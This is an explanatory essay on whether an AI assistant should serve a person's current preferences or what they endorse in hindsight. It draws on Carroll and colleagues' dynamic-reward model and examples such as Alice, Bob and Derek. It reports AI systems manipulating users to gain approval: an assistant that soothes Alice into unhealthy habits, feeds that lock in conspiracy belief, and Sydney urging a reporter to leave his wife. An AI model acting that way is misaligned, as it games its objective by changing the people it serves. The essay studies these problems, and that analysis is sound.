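# Current preferences or endorsement in hindsight: which judgement should an AI serve?

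## Whose judgement counts when a person's preferences change

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. An assistant that works for one person needs a value specification, which is a rule for what counts as good for that person. Most alignment methods assume that the person's preferences stay fixed. Engineers obtain one measure of what the person wants, then train the system to score as high on it as possible. But people's preferences change over a lifetime, and sometimes within an afternoon, and the systems they use every day are among the causes. An assistant may then have to choose between what the person wanted when they gave the instructions and what they prefer once they are living with the results.

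*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant must either break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation or override an adult's present choice about what to eat.

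In the second version of the story, unlike the first, the assistant changes Alice. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than repeatedly urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her fast-food habit, and she ends up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that her satisfaction is real. When asked at the end, Alice approves of what the assistant did. But when she first asked for help, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called the soothing manipulative.

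An assistant that weighs one Alice against another also helps to determine, through its own actions, which Alices there will be. This makes its task different from the similar problem of weighing one citizen against another, which economists and voting theorists have studied for a long time.

### Two specifications

A prospective specification evaluates outcomes by the preferences the person has before the AI acts, while a retrospective specification uses what the person endorses afterwards. Endorsement means considered approval of an action, an outcome or a change in oneself, so a person who has merely stopped complaining has not endorsed anything. In the case of the soothed Alice, the assistant failed her by the preferences she had when she asked for help, but did well by her judgement at the end.

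Neither definition fixes exactly when Alice's judgement counts. "Before the AI acts" could mean before she and the assistant came to any arrangement, when she wanted to eat well, or just before it places tonight's order, when she wants a burger. A defender of prospective specifications has to choose between these times, and Alice's original instruction was her own attempt to choose the earlier one. "After" is just as inexact, because Alice may approve of the meal straight after eating it and regret it ten years later, when she needs a cardiologist.

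In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This includes habits and emotional reactions as well as deliberate choices. In their account, preferences change with a person's surroundings and skills, because people tend to like what they find easy. Preferences also change with behaviour, because people come to like what they do. A recommender system that alters only what someone clicks on may therefore, in time, change what that person enjoys. Franklin and colleagues use this to argue against a common defence of behavioural design, that it merely influences behaviour and leaves people's options open. If behaviour feeds back into preference, an assistant in daily use will probably change its user's preferences somewhat, whether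 or not anyone intended it, and serving current preferences will differ from serving what the user endorses in hindsight even in quite ordinary cases.

People also have preferences about their preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. For example, Alice wants a burger but wishes she didn't. Franklin and colleagues distinguish these from preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference comes about. Alice might be glad to lose her taste for burgers by learning to cook but object strongly to losing it through hypnosis, even though she would end up with the same taste. An assistant that consults Alice beforehand could ask what she wants to eat, what sort of eater she wants to be, and whether she minds being soothed.

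### The dilemma

Each specification faces an objection that can be set out in a few steps. The one against prospective specifications runs:

1. A prospective specification settles what the AI should do by the preferences the person holds before it acts.
2. Those preferences sometimes conflict with one another, and the AI will meet situations that the person has never thought about.
3. In such cases, an AI that follows the earlier preferences can bring about outcomes that the person later rejects, and rejects for good reasons.
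4. So an AI under a prospective specification will sometimes serve a judgement that the person was right to abandon.

The objection to retrospective specifications runs:

1. A retrospective specification counts an outcome as good if the person endorses it afterwards.
2. What the person endorses afterwards depends partly on what the AI has done to them in the meantime.
3. Some ways of producing endorsement do the person no good by any standard except the one they produce.
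4. So an AI under a retrospective specification can succeed by changing the person instead of helping them.

The third premise is the most open to dispute in both arguments. Someone who thinks that most changes of mind are drift and carry no authority will not accept the first argument's premise that later rejections rest on good reasons. Someone who values education will hesitate to accept the third premise of the second argument, at least for most cases, because teachers change their pupils' standards, and a pupil's later approval is normally a sign that the teaching went well.

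The two premises are compatible, however, because some later judgements can be better than the earlier ones, as the first objection requires, while others are worse, as the second requires. If both premises are true, the weight an AI should give a judgement must depend on more than its date, such as what the person knew when making it or how they came to hold it.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a person, X, who is not poor. In his example, X would put consumption ahead of saving if poor, but now believes that a poor X would save. An AI meant to respect X's preferences about life in poverty has to choose between what X would judge if poor and what X now thinks about being poor.

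The first has the advantage of coming from someone who knows the situation. But X does not have this preference and may never have it, and there may be no single such preference. An X bankrupted by medical bills might want different things from an X who drank the money away or lost it on one doubtful investment. The AI's own actions might also affect how X becomes poor. If it takes its instructions from the poor X, it would then partly determine what those instructions are.

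X's present judgement avoids that problem, at least for now, because the AI has not yet done anything. Its weakness is that X is judging one life with the outlook of another. If X became poor and the AI held them to a savings plan because of what they said when they were richer, they could end up furious with their past self and still be stuck with the plan.

Armstrong adds a third statement to clarify the second. X might say that if they were poor, they would have their personal accountant advise them on the best plan for poor people. This rests on a factual mistake about what poverty is like, so an AI can discount it. "If I were poor, I would save" is harder to dismiss. It is false as a forecast of X's behaviour, but it can also be read as X's view about how to live when money is short. X holds that preference today, and the fact that a poor X would act otherwise does not refute it. Armstrong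 does not choose between the two judgements. He asks that any method for piecing together a person's preferences reach an acceptable result whichever judgement takes priority, which is difficult when they conflict.

### Where current training stands

The choice between a person's earlier and later judgement already arises in ordinary training practice. Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. In the version with human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will favour. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues liken the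 standard form of this method to a retrospective specification, because people compare the outputs after reading them, when any persuasion in the text may already have influenced them. If developers instead learn one user's preferences at the outset, freeze them in a reward model and train an assistant to score well on that model over long conversations, the result resembles a prospective specification. Carroll and colleagues caution that these correspondences are loose and depend, among other things, on whether the people giving feedback are judging their own dealings with the system or someone else's.

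### A model in which the person can change

Arguments about Alice and X are easy to muddle because "what she wants" can refer to different moments. Carroll and colleagues keep these moments separate in a formal model that extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision that unfolds in steps. A Markov decision process has a set of states of the world, S, and a set of actions, A. A transition rule, T, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A single reward function, R, which never changes, assigns a number to each step. A policy specifies what the AI does in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

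The dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person. Its parts are:

- the states S and the actions A, as before;
- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person might be in, each written θ (theta);
- a transition rule that takes the current state s, the current cognitive state θ and the AI's action a, and gives the probability of each next pair, s′ and θ′;
- a separate reward function Rθ for every θ, which gives the value of each step as the person would evaluate it when in that cognitive state.

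At each step, the AI acts, and the state of the world and the person's cognitive state may both change. Any of the reward functions can score the step, including those that belong to cognitive states the person is not in at the time, so the model can represent disagreement between a person's judgements at different times. For example, Alice's present reward function can be used to evaluate an evening on which a contented Alice eats a burger, and the contented Alice's reward function can be used to evaluate today.

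A cognitive state, θ, covers everything in a person that affects their evaluations, including values, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing techniques for learning what people want cannot separate these things. For example, such a technique may infer from a poor chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. They agree that it would be odd to say someone's preferences had changed because they had just eaten breakfast or learned a fact about the world, and they let whoever uses the model decide what belongs in θ. As a result, a change in θ could represent growing wiser, getting hungry or falling for a lie, and the notation does not distinguish between them.

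Both specifications now have an exact form. Write θ₀ for the person's cognitive state at the start, and number the steps by t. The prospective specification tells the AI to maximise the expected value of

Σ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

the sum over all steps of their value by the person's starting standards. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. The retrospective specification, their final-reward objective, has the same sum with one substitution: the cognitive state at the end of the process replaces θ₀, and it scores every step, including the first. These are two choices among many. Any rule that assigns a number to a complete history of world states, cognitive states and actions would give the AI something definite to maximise, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

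Including the person's cognitive state θ in the state s does not seem to settle whose judgement counts. A reader who knows decision theory may suspect that this step makes the extra machinery unnecessary, since a single reward function could then take θ into account. Carroll and colleagues reply that the proposal can mean two things. It may mean that each moment should be judged by the person's standards at that moment, which is one more contestable answer to the question of whose judgement counts. Or it may leave open which standards to use, in which case the question is still unanswered. They prove that once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be rewritten with a single fixed reward function, but the rewriting does not help anyone choose the objective.

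Sometimes an AI doesn't have to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences, because the same policy is best under both. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total when Rθ scores every step. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. Scores can differ without making a problem ambiguous. For example, a person in one cognitive state might give 5 to the AI's doing nothing and 0 to its intervening, and in another state give 25 and 20. Never intervening is the best policy on both sets of scores.

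### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the smallest example with this feature, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. The outside world has only one state and plays no part. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. At each step the system either shows him the content, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state or leaves him there.

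Each showing is worth −100 by Bob's natural standards and +100 by his influenced standards. Both figures come from Carroll and colleagues. The zeros in the table are a convention that lets the other entries be read as losses and gains relative to leaving Bob alone.

| Standards that do the scoring | System shows the content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural standards | −100 | 0 |
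| Bob's influenced standards | +100 | 0 |

Each row applies regardless of Bob's state when the system acts. By his natural standards, Bob wants never to see the content, even when he is a conspiracy theorist, while by his influenced standards he wants always to see it, even when he is no longer one.

If the system shows Bob the content at each of three steps, the total is −300 by natural standards and +300 by influenced standards. If it never shows the content, both totals are 0. If it shows the content once and then leaves him alone, they are −100 and +100. Never showing it is best by natural standards, and always showing it is best by influenced standards. Because no policy is best by both, the problem is normatively ambiguous. To reach this result, we only need to rank the policies separately by each set of standards. Adding the two Bobs' scores together would require comparing a hundred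 points of the natural Bob's displeasure with a hundred points of the influenced Bob's pleasure, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such a comparison makes sense.

Under the prospective specification, the natural Bob scores all three steps, whatever the system does. Under the retrospective one, the Bob who exists at the end scores them, and the system's last action determines which Bob that is. This part of the example is artificial, because real people do not return to their old convictions as soon as a feed stops, but it makes the judge's dependence on the system easy to see.

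Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the numbers in their example. If the influenced Bob also scored the content below doing nothing, as he might if he believed in the conspiracy but wished he had never heard of it, he and the uninfluenced Bob would agree and there would be no ambiguity. They defend the numbers as the sort a person would report. A man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists could well say that he doesn't want to be shown such content, especially if he had somehow become one of them.

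A more serious limitation is that the reward functions score what happens at each step and have no separate term for the change in Bob. His natural wish not to become a conspiracy theorist appears only in the −100 he gives to the action that would make him one. That score could reflect dislike of the content or dislike of what the content would make of him, and the model has no way to separate the two. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also evaluate the change from one reward function to another, which would represent the preference-change preferences of Franklin and colleagues separately. Carroll and colleagues also assume throughout that the AI already knows every reward function and how its actions move the person between them. No real system knows this, but even a designer with complete and accurate knowledge of both Bobs would still have to decide which of them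 the system should serve.

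## Serving current preferences: the case for it, and the trouble with conflict and unfamiliar situations

The plainest argument for a prospective specification is that the person instructing the assistant already exists and can answer questions about the instructions. The later person, whose approval a retrospective specification counts, does not exist yet, and what they will be like depends partly on what the assistant does. If Alice says that she wants no help with fast food and the assistant overrules her on behalf of a future Alice, it is relying on its own forecast of what she will approve of instead of deferring to an adult about how to live.

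A second argument concerns consent. A surgeon who ignores a refusal wrongs the patient, even if the patient wakes up grateful. The gratitude is evidence that the operation went well, but the surgeon still acted without permission. Similarly, a skilled persuader could probably bring some people to endorse giving away their savings, but that doesn't entitle anyone to empty their accounts today.

The third argument is about incentives, and it matters most to people who design AI systems. Under a prospective specification, the standards for scoring the outcome are fixed before the AI first acts, so it can't raise its score by making the person easier to please. The assistant that soothed Alice into enjoying her burgers would have scored badly. This protection doesn't require anyone to define or detect manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that scoring by initial preferences removes the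 direct incentive to influence people, but they show that indirect incentives remain.

### Correcting for false beliefs

Taken literally, serving current preferences would mean acting on people's mistakes. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to get her to the station for the 22:40 train, which the railway has cancelled. She wants to get home and wrongly believes the train is running. A sensible assistant would correct that belief and still help her get home. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the general version of this approach, in which the AI aims at what a person's preferences would be if the person were better informed. Carroll and colleagues mention a formal counterpart that scores every step as the person would score it with correct beliefs, so that an AI gains nothing by deceiving the person.

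Most defenders of current preferences would accept this refinement, since Alice's goals remain her own, but it is less clear where the correcting should stop. Learning that a train is cancelled would barely change Alice, but a vivid and complete understanding of what ten years of heart disease are like might change her more. With enough added information, the assistant would be serving an idealised Alice. Serving what an idealised person would endorse is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.

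Preferences can also change without the person learning anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list drift, deliberate self-change (such as practising an art in order to appreciate it) and adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In such cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so correcting beliefs doesn't help an assistant choose between them.

### Bob from both starting points

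The initial-reward objective scores every step by the person's starting standards, so its recommendations depend on where the person starts. If Bob starts in his natural state, a system that could show him conspiracy content leaves him alone, as most people would want.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system scores well each time it shows him the content, so it does so at every step. This keeps him in the influenced state, when doing nothing would have let him return to his natural one. Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that he changes back anyway. If he does, he wants never to see the content again, but the best policy under the objective is still to show it to him and return him to the influenced state, because the objective still uses his earlier preferences. This is lock-in, which means keeping a person at the preferences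 they held when the specification was fixed.

The two cases differ only in when the designers recorded the preferences. The objective protects natural Bob because someone consulted him before the influence began. Real users, however, usually come to a new assistant after years of advertising and recommendation feeds, some of which they might have refused if anyone had asked.

The second case also qualifies the argument from incentives. An objective has an influence incentive if every best way of meeting it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing (the inaction baseline). Here, Bob would be freed if the AI did nothing, and every best policy prevents that. The system isn't rewarded for his later approval, but it still changes how his preferences develop.

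Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which developers train a therapy chatbot on a frozen reward model of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may well encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A defender of prospective specifications can reply that Charlie presumably also wants to get better, which is a current preference too. This defence works only if the reward model gives that wish more weight than his liking for responses that agree with him.

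Some writers on alignment describe this as a choice between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI keeps the aims that people had when its developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned one updates as people change. Everyday requests have the same ambiguity. A regular customer who tells a café to "bring me the special every Friday", on a day when the special is lasagne, might want lasagne every week or whatever is on the board. The initial-reward objective is static. It suits a narrow purpose that people are unlikely to have good reason to revise, such as keeping people away from buried nuclear waste. It suits a general assistant less well, and a society that built its institutions around static systems would find it harder to act on any moral progress it made. A dynamic target avoids this problem, but an AI can change that target by influencing what the person wants.

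### The poet who gets what he wanted

Serving someone's current preferences can lock those preferences in, but it can also drive the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He does nothing about this ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would find that he disliked the life.

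By Derek's initial standards, a life as a poet scores higher than the life he has. The assistant can obtain that higher score only by encouraging him, which changes his standards. Because the assistant counts only his initial standards, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. By his new standards, each step is worth −10, so after fifty steps the total is −500, while the total that the assistant maximises continues to rise. The policy would be the same if the −10 were any other negative number, so there is no limit to how badly the initial-reward objective can do by the standards of the person living with the result.

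How much this counts against prospective specifications depends on what Derek wanted at the start. He accepted unhappiness in advance, as people do when they train for a marathon or start a doctorate, so his unhappiness alone doesn't show that the assistant failed him. But he may not have accepted ceasing to care about poetry. Suppose someone had asked him at the start whether he wanted to be a poet even if he came to wish he weren't. If he had said yes, the assistant would be following a clear but unattractive instruction. If he had said no, he wanted to be a poet only as long as he kept wanting it, and a full statement of his initial preferences would have included an instruction to stop once he no longer did.

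Part of the trouble lies in the formal model, which can't represent that condition because it has no term for changes in the person. The rest is practical. Hardly anyone attaches such conditions when saying what they want, so an assistant that has heard only "I want to be a poet" must guess them.

### A person who wants incompatible things

Derek at least begins with a single greatest ambition. Other people have several preferences that conflict, so the instruction to serve their current preferences may not determine what an AI should do. Suppose Nadia is choosing between three jobs and cares equally about pay, free time and how interesting the work is.

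| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Free time | B | C | A |
| Interest | C | A | B |

When she compares two jobs, she prefers the one that is better on two of the three counts. She prefers A to B for its pay and interest, B to C for its pay and free time, and C to A for its free time and interest. Her preferences form a circle, so no job is best.

An assistant that helps her choose by asking two questions determines the result by the order in which it asks them. If it first asks her to compare A with B, and then the winner with C, she ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, she ends up with B. It does this without telling her anything false or changing any of her preferences. So fixing the standards in advance does not stop the assistant from steering the result here, though that was its purpose.

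In other cases, a person has no preference between the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a materially secure one without political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose, so preferences are not basic facts about people. Kanwal and Tran stress in *Constructive Alignment* that interaction with adaptive technology is part of this construction. If they are right, an assistant that asks Nadia what she wants sometimes helps form the preference she reports.

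*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, models a conflicted person as several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world and some mechanism that turns the parts' wishes into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts wish for, or what the parts would settle on in a better bargain than the person manages alone.

The essay gives an example of how each of the first two readings can cause harm. In one, a user asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant serves the request as given, works out that friends, family, sport and art compete for the user's attention, and tries to make the user care less about them. In the other, a user asks for a holiday destination to visit with their partner. The assistant considers the parts behind the request, simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and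 concludes that the user really wants to break up. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

Both assistants can claim to serve preferences the user has today. The essay makes a similar point about a real conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a striking story, and the conversation gave him one.

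Conflicts among a person's current preferences weaken the claim that the present person offers a clear target because we can ask them. These conflicts don't favour a retrospective specification, since later selves have them too.

### The same question on different days

A prospective specification also needs people's answers to stay stable long enough to record. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this stability in *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

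The researchers invited people to five online sessions, with up to three days between them. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients shuffled so that people would not remember them. Two of the six were easy, because seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

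On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more in the difficult ones. Keswani and colleagues define a person's usual answer as the one the person gave at least half the time. Over the six to ten showings of each scenario, even someone answering by coin flip would therefore depart from it only about 34% to 38% of the time. On the least stable scenario, then, people were roughly halfway between perfect consistency and chance.

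Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between sessions fell slightly as the time between them grew (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their models. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. Small neural networks trained to predict each person's held-out choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. For the group unstable on both, the individual models also grew less accurate as time passed after training, and this decline was clear for three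 of the four sessions used to train them.

What an AI should do about this depends on why people changed their answers, which the choices don't reveal. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their early answers deserve more weight if they were getting tired, but the later ones do if they were working out what mattered to them. Some of the instability must be noise, since the repeats within a session were too close together for much moral growth. But instability also rose with how difficult a person found a scenario and how many features they took into account, which suggests that some of it reflects real difficulty in deciding. The paper acknowledges that the study lasted only days, the patients were hypothetical, and the participants were lay people who don't allocate kidneys. The results still matter for prospective specifications, because designers who record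 preferences in a single sitting are sampling from answers that vary, most of all on hard questions.

### Reading preferences off behaviour

Designers might hope to do better by watching what people do over months and using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. But behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether observation can separate the two.

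Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Even if the observer knows this policy perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the policy alone doesn't determine the reward function, because for any reward function some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. A man who eats a doughnut every morning may want the doughnut, or he may want to avoid it and plan badly.

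| What he wants | How he chooses | How an AI would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he does | Picks the best action | Keep the doughnuts coming |
| The opposite of what he does | Picks the worst action | Stop him doing anything he usually does |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Any way at all |
| Pleasure, but health more | Gives in when tired | Perhaps remove the doughnuts |

All four rows fit a lifetime of breakfasts. Most people would choose the last, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that science's usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Each of the first three rows needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. The last needs a much longer program, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. A full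 account of a person would have to include facts like those from one experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The sensible explanation of the man's behaviour has an equally simple opposite, in which his reward function has the reverse sign and the planner seeks low reward. Both explanations produce the same behaviour, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between an AI that helps him and one that works against everything he values. Without some restriction on the reward function R, any policy the AI adopts risks at least half of the greatest loss possible in that environment.

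Armstrong and Mindermann limit the result to programming languages in which a few basic operations are short, and they argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are complex. They also observe that people infer one another's wishes fairly well every day. They conclude that people do this by sharing assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone can't supply these.

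Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time and attention. It treats many errors as the result of thinking quickly and gives more weight to decisions people made slowly. It would rule out the second row of the table, because nobody saves effort by reliably choosing the worst option. It is a promising answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, and the kind they asked for. But a designer who adopts it has decided which of a person's choices express what they want, so the resulting "current preferences" are partly the designer's interpretation.

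*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why choices do not by themselves determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. How often someone chooses one action over another reveals at most the difference in value between the two, and many combinations of rewards and beliefs produce the same differences. When an observer knows the reward, as when a player serves to win a game, they can make progress on inferring the beliefs. Alice's assistant doesn't know the reward, because her wishes are what it is trying to learn. This is a problem for the proposal to correct preferences for false beliefs, because the correction requires knowing which part of her behaviour comes from belief.

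*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. An observer who assumes only that this person's mistakes become negligible on average over time can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but generally nothing about how they rank the other actions. That is enough for an assistant that copies the person's choices, but an assistant that has to act when the first choice is unavailable needs the rest of the ranking.

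In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that watching a user's choices can fail completely even when the only question is whether the user is biased. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options, each of which succeeds with some probability, and learns from the results. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, and a gloomy diner notices only half of the good meals. This diner will behave exactly like an unbiased one whose restaurants are good 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only where the two diners eat can do no better than guess which one is biased, however long the record.

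Biechy and colleagues found a test that works under certain conditions for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The AI makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and carries on. The test does not work for every kind of bias, and it does not help with the gloomy diner. Where it does work, the AI must interfere with a person's life to learn what they want, yet under a prospective specification the preferences that count are those the person has before the AI acts.

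### Preferences outside the conditions that formed them

Even if an AI knew exactly what a person prefers in every situation they have met, it could still face situations unlike any of those. A situation is out-of-distribution when it differs so much from those in which a preference was formed or observed that the preference gives no reliable guidance.

Ruth often visits her father. Her assistant has noticed that she will give up about $20 of paid work for each extra hour with him, and that she has never spent more than ten hours a week there. Suppose the assistant can now build a software copy of her father, with his voice and most of his memories, which she can talk to at any hour.

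Ruth's preference doesn't settle whether an hour with the copy counts as an hour with her father. So far, the voice, the memories and the man himself have always come together, so none of her choices has shown which of them she values. Asking her may not help much, because she has never had to apply the concept "my father" to a case like this one and may not know the answer.

If the assistant answers on her behalf, the result can be extreme. Suppose it counts the copy as her father and extends the $20 rate to every hour. Spending all 168 hours of the week with the copy is then worth $3,360, compared with $200 for her ten hours now, so the best plan leaves her no time to sleep. If the value instead levels off after ten hours, which fits the evidence equally well, the same week is worth $200. If the copy is not her father, the hours with it might be worth nothing, or less than nothing if she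 finds it grotesque. Her past behaviour doesn't favour any of these figures over the others.

This problem gets worse as the number of options an AI can consider grows. A planner that searches many possible worlds for the highest score will tend to find worlds whose scores are overestimated, since an overestimate is one way to get the highest score. Ordinary errors that did little harm when the choice was between visiting on Saturday or Sunday then determine the plan.

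Reward models learn people's judgements in one context and are unlikely to carry over to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a practical lesson from this narrower case. They suggest that a good assistant does not extend a person's preferences to new contexts without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and does not pretend to know which is better. This advice would stop Ruth's assistant from filling her week, but it does not cover what the assistant should do if Ruth understands the options and asks it to decide.

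### Asking again, asking about preferences, and staying away

An obvious response to most of these problems is to keep asking people what they want. An assistant that checks with Ruth each week won't run her life by extrapolating from last year's visits, and one that checks with Derek will learn that he has come to hate poetry.

Suppose the system in Bob's case consults him at every step and plans by whatever standards he then has. If he is influenced and changes back by chance, the system now respects the change and leaves him alone, whereas a system with the fixed objective would have returned him to the conspiracy content. But if he starts in his natural state and becomes influenced by chance, the system starts showing him the content and keeps showing it, even though leaving him alone would have let him recover. Re-asking therefore removes one form of lock-in but introduces another, in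 which chance determines which preferences the system reinforces. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically retraining a reward model, since someone who is already locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are.

The kidney study suggests another danger. If a person usually refuses some irreversible step but says yes 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, an assistant that asks daily and acts on the first yes has an 89% chance of getting one within ten days. If the person says yes only 6% of the time, the chance is still 46%. Real answers are not fully independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that frequent asking protects people only if the assistant needs more than one yes before doing something they can't undo.

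A second response is to ask people which preferences they want to have, as well as which they do have. Alice wants the burger and wishes she didn't, and an assistant that knows both facts has a reason to side with the wish. Where such meta-preferences are stable, they settle many everyday conflicts. *The self-unalignment problem* objects that they tend to move the conflict to the meta-preferences themselves. A person's preferences and meta-preferences can fit together in more than one way, and nothing in the person determines which way is right. Influenced Bob might be glad to be a conspiracy theorist and natural Bob glad not to be, and each one's preferences would then match his meta-preferences.

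People's views about their own values are not especially steady either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study they cite, experimenters argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about choice under risk, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. An assistant that appeals to meta-preferences therefore faces the same instability, on questions that most people have thought about less.

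The third response is to avoid situations where a person's preferences give no clear answer. If nobody can say whether a rough software copy of a man preserves what mattered about him, that is a reason not to make one. People might well endorse this rule for themselves, since few would want an AI to act on whatever answer it could get out of them about a world chosen for its strangeness. The rule applies only to morally ambiguous situations, not to every new one. If Ruth's father moved to a base on Mars and called her every evening, the situation would be new, but she would clearly still be talking to her father.

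Of the three responses, this one does the most to prevent extreme mistakes, and it suits cases where waiting does little harm. But people want advanced AI partly for things nobody has seen before, such as new medicines and new ways of living, and some of these will be morally ambiguous when they first appear. An assistant also has to recognise an ambiguous situation before it can avoid one, and that takes much of the judgement it lacks. Avoidance can also do harm. If Ruth's father is dying, the chance to make a copy will soon be gone, so an assistant that avoids the question has in effect decided against the copy for her.

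## Serving what the person would endorse afterwards: the case for hindsight

If Ruth's assistant makes the copy of her father, few people will be better placed to judge that decision than Ruth a year later. By then she will have talked to the copy on good days and bad, and will know whether it makes her miss him more or less. A retrospective specification uses that later judgement, where her earlier preferences gave no clear answer.

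A retrospective specification also spares people a task they do badly. Derek only has to report on the life he is living, whereas a prospective specification would require him to say in advance whether he would still want to be a poet after he had stopped caring about poetry. The assistant still has to predict his verdict before it acts, but each verdict it collects can improve the next prediction.

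### Three sources of a later verdict

Suppose Ruth leaned against the copy at first and now says she is glad to have it. She could have reached that view in several ways:

- **More information.** She feared that the copy would be a crude imitation, and it turned out to remember her childhood better than she does.
- **More reflection.** She learned nothing new, but she thought for longer about what she valued in her father and decided that the conversations mattered most.
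- **A changed evaluator.** After a year with a companion who never argues or falls ill, she has lost patience with people who do, and she now prefers the copy to the man.

We can tell these apart by asking whether the earlier Ruth would have agreed if she'd had the same facts and all the time she needed to think. If so, the later verdict corrects the earlier one by her own standards, and she has little reason to complain that the assistant followed it. If she would still have objected, the earlier and later Ruth disagree about what is good, and the later view isn't right merely because it came later. The case for hindsight therefore rests on the person having learned more or thought longer. Relying on hindsight is dangerous when her values have changed, because an AI can gain her approval by changing them.

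Philosophers draw a similar distinction between kinds of transformative experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an epistemic transformation gives someone knowledge of what an experience is like that they could not have had without it, while a personal transformation changes their core preferences and goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the epistemic kind with the durian, a pungent fruit. People who have never eaten one cannot learn from a description how they will value the taste until they try it.

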